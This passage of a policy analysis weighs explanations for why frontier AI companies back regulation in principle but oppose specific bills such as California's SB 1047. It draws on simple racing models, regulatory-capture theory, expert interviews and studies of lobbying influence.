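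The argument about China therefore depends on how much business companies would lose because of a safety rule. Abiri's claim that regulation slows development only slightly implies that the loss would be small. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, takes the loss more seriously. He argues that a state that slows its own AI development risks falling behind rivals, so lasting restraint requires international verification. A company that opposes domestic rules for this reason should be asking for internationally verified agreements.

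Weak enforcement can also turn firms against a law. Racing is worth an extra 18 to a firm, so the expected penalty must exceed 18 to deter it. If regulators catch a quarter of violations, the fine has to exceed 72. With a fine of 40, the expected penalty is 10, so both firms still race, and each gets 10 instead of the 20 it would get with no law.

This worry is reasonable, because SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue of the large developers it covers. A firm with this worry would probably ask for heavier penalties and better inspections, but in 2024 the companies mostly complained that SB 1047's penalties and liability were too strong. Anthropic's 2026 proposal for fines that rise with global revenue fits the explanation better.

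It is simpler to assume that the public would bear most of the damage from an accident. Suppose that slower development shrinks the market to 80, and that an accident costs each firm only 20. With the law, each firm gets half the market, 40, minus an expected accident loss of 2, which leaves 38. Without it, each gets 50 minus 10, or 40. Both firms would therefore rather race, however much an accident costs everyone else. This would explain why companies fight over liability, which makes them pay for more of the harm they cause. It fits less well for an executive who has warned of human extinction, since the executive would be among the victims.

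### Rules that burden rivals

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries acquire regulation and design it mainly for their own benefit. Applied to AI, the argument is that fixed compliance costs burden small companies more than large ones. A $5 million audit would cost 0.05 per cent of revenue for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, but 10 per cent for a start-up with $50 million. On this view, large developers would favour expensive rules that apply to everyone and resist exemptions for small companies.

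The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the "Bootlegger and Baptist" theory to AI. The name comes from bans on Sunday alcohol sales, which religious campaigners supported out of conviction and illegal sellers supported for profit. In R Street's version, AI safety advocates are the Baptists. The theory can apply even if the advocates are sincere and do not know that they are helping anyone's business.

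Metcalf's 2025 paper in the journal *AI & Society*, which Longterm Wiki summarises, argues that AI safety regulation is particularly vulnerable to capture by powerful incumbents, who can exploit it for economic or political advantage. *Law Proofing the Future* likewise expects companies such as Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them. Both arguments concern what could happen and do not establish that a particular company asked for safety rules to hurt competitors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, nonetheless observes that in recent decades technology companies have seldom lobbied for new barriers against competitors and have more often turned existing rules to their advantage.

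Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with people who work on AI policy in January and February 2024. The interviewees were mostly researchers, think-tank staff and advocates in the United States, but included one current and one former congressional staffer. The interviewer showed each expert a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

Most of the experts feared that companies would win weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed whether companies use AI policy to affect competition, and two doubted that they do. One said developers had not yet turned their models into successful products, which is no longer true. The other thought legal barriers hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. A former congressional staffer suggested a milder motive, which is that a large company may want the law to require what it already does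 so that its competitors must pay for the same precautions. Anthropic's 2025 proposal to make existing disclosure practices mandatory fits this description.

The study's experts were not a random sample, and the researchers contacted nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time, so the answers are outsiders' impressions. The list of methods of influence may also have prompted some answers. Experts in only four interviews identified donations and gifts as an important form of influence, but the interviews took place before the AI super PACs existed. Most of the experts did not think industry had already captured US AI policy.

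Wei and colleagues also question whether some accusations of regulatory capture are sincere, including those by Yann LeCun and Andreessen Horowitz. A company or investor that would profit from having no rules has its own motive to accuse a rival of wanting rules for profit.

### General support and specific costs

An executive can call for regulation without committing the company to much, because a speech does not specify who must do what by when. Once a bill sets out those details, the company's lawyers can calculate the cost of complying. The company may then oppose the bill even if the executive was sincere, just as many people sincerely favour higher public spending until they see how much tax they would have to pay.

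If this explains the gap, a company's support should fall as a rule becomes more specific, more expensive and more likely to pass. It should return when legislators propose something the company already does. Wei and colleagues, relying on press reports, write that many companies that publicly support AI regulation are much less supportive in private.

AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* makes a similar charge about SB 1047. The institute, a critic of AI companies, says large parts of the industry fought a bill that set basic requirements for a very narrow class of models. The bill did cover few models, but this description understates the liability and penalties that companies objected to.

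### Disagreement over design

Companies can agree that AI is dangerous and still disagree about whether the law should regulate the model itself, which puts the burden on developers, or particular uses, such as hiring. Carnegie Endowment (2025) sees serious objections to both. Rules on uses can still hurt developers, even though they may look lighter, because they can discourage customers from adopting AI and so reduce demand for the models.

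A company that objects only to a bill's design should name the faulty clause and offer an alternative of similar strength. It should also view the bill more favourably once legislators fix that clause.

Companies often say that the science of testing is too immature for detailed rules. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that this claim helps them keep regulation voluntary. The paper builds on legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 study of file-sharing software, which showed that engineers can design technology to reduce the burden of obeying the law. Some designs help companies avoid a rule. In 2021, for example, Google told the EU that privacy-protecting techniques could make it impossible to show compliance with proposed requirements for training data.

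Yew and Judge count safety tests among the technical practices that can influence rules before they exist. Developers describe their tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary safety policies, but tell legislators that the science is too young for binding law. More research then makes the voluntary policies look more credible, which makes it easier to delay binding law. One of Yew and Judge's examples is Amodei's letter on SB 1047, in which he called the science's "nascency" a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

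Yew and Judge analyse selected documents. They do not measure whether these practices delayed any law, and they do not claim that the tests are useless. The developers' two statements can both be true, because a test may be good enough to guide a company's own decisions but too unreliable to justify a fine. But the companies know more about the tests than anyone else, so legislators cannot easily tell whether the science has matured. A staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies "prefer to have fights" over technical details, where officials are at a disadvantage.

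### Different people and changed beliefs

"OpenAI" or "Google" can refer to a chief executive, researchers, lobbyists and investors who want different things. Investors who have paid for data centres need the company to sell products soon, and a policy team may see its job as defeating costly bills. If this explains the gap, statements by different people at a company should conflict, while each person's own statements should stay fairly consistent over time.

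Some of the record is consistent with disagreement inside companies. Microsoft's chief scientist criticised a ban on state AI laws while the company's lobbyists reportedly worked for it. OpenAI employees objected to a political network that the company's president was funding. One expert in the study by Wei and colleagues thought that people with more self-interested goals can co-opt sincere support for regulation, sometimes by accident.

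A chief executive can overrule the policy staff, so a conflict between a company's stated beliefs and its policy positions that lasts for years suggests that the leadership accepts it, though one that lasts a few weeks may be poor coordination. Internal disagreement cannot explain why Altman himself asked for much lighter rules in 2025 than in 2023.

Altman may have changed his mind about China, and Amodei says that growing evidence of danger changed his position. A real change of belief should affect everything a company does at about the same time, including its private lobbying, and should survive a change of government. OpenAI's public positions, including its written plan and its endorsements of state bills, became stricter together in 2026. Nobody outside the company can check whether its lobbyists also changed their requests, and a Democratic Congress has not yet taken office, so it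 is unclear whether the new positions would survive one.

### SB 1047, preemption and chips

The competition explanation does not easily fit SB 1047. The bill would have bound all the largest developers, yet only one of the six companies, xAI, clearly supported it. The view that incumbents wanted to burden smaller rivals is also hard to reconcile with the bill, because Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it even though it exempted most start-ups.

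Anthropic acted much like a company that objected to the bill's design, although its alternative was weaker than the original bill. That explanation fits OpenAI less well, because the federal bills it preferred imposed no safety duties on developers. A better explanation for OpenAI's position is that a company gives up little by supporting regulation in general terms.

OpenAI wanted voluntary testing in exchange for the 2025 moratorium on state laws, and Google, Meta and Microsoft reportedly backed the moratorium as it stood. Firms that felt trapped in a race should have demanded binding federal rules in return. A wish for uniform rules explains why these companies preferred one federal law to fifty state laws, but not why they would accept having neither.

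The dispute over federal preemption of state AI laws also counts against the explanation that large developers support regulation to protect themselves from smaller competitors. Small companies have the most trouble following fifty different sets of rules, so a large developer that wanted this protection should have welcomed separate state laws.

Anthropic opposed the moratorium, as the competition explanation predicts. OpenAI's support for mandatory audits in 2026 also fits that explanation, though a new view of the danger would explain its change of position equally well. A company that mainly wants its rivals to be bound should also be able to accept floor preemption, which leaves stricter state laws in place, because those laws would bind its rivals too.

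Nvidia's position on chip exports matches its interest in selling chips, but two explanations both predict that Anthropic would support export controls. Controls on sales to China would hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors. In the game-theoretic model, they would also reduce the share that a foreign rival could take, so a domestic safety rule would have less of a downside.

Altman doubts that chip controls work. If he is right, domestic rules would hurt American developers more, so his doubts are at least consistent with the light rules he wanted in 2025.

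### Does the influence change outcomes?

A company's motive does not determine whether it gets what it wants. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture, tried the list on 25 articles, and then used it to label 75 Reuters news articles by hand. They found 249 instances across the 100 articles, and the most common types were shaping public debate and evading or stretching existing law. The companies and officials in the articles most often justified themselves by saying that regulation stifles innovation.

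The count shows which tactics journalists reported, not how often companies used them or whether they worked. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure the extent of capture. They also wrongly describe technology companies' $1 million gifts to Trump's inaugural committee as contributions to his campaign, which federal law bars corporations from making.

Research on federal agencies gets closer to measuring outcomes, but its results conflict. According to a review by Tran and colleagues, early studies found little evidence that businesses had disproportionate influence over rules. Later work by Yackee and colleagues did find such influence. In another study, 115 former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations, which large companies can easily supply. But studies that use software to compare large numbers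 of comments with final rules find weak associations at best. This research covers agency rules, while most of the important disputes over frontier AI have been about bills in legislatures.

A better test would list every request each company made and count the refusals as well as the successes. On SB 1047, legislators granted some of Anthropic's main requests and refused others, but only softened the duties that Meta had attacked. Anthropic may have gained influence by offering its support in exchange for changes, or legislators may have found its requests more reasonable.
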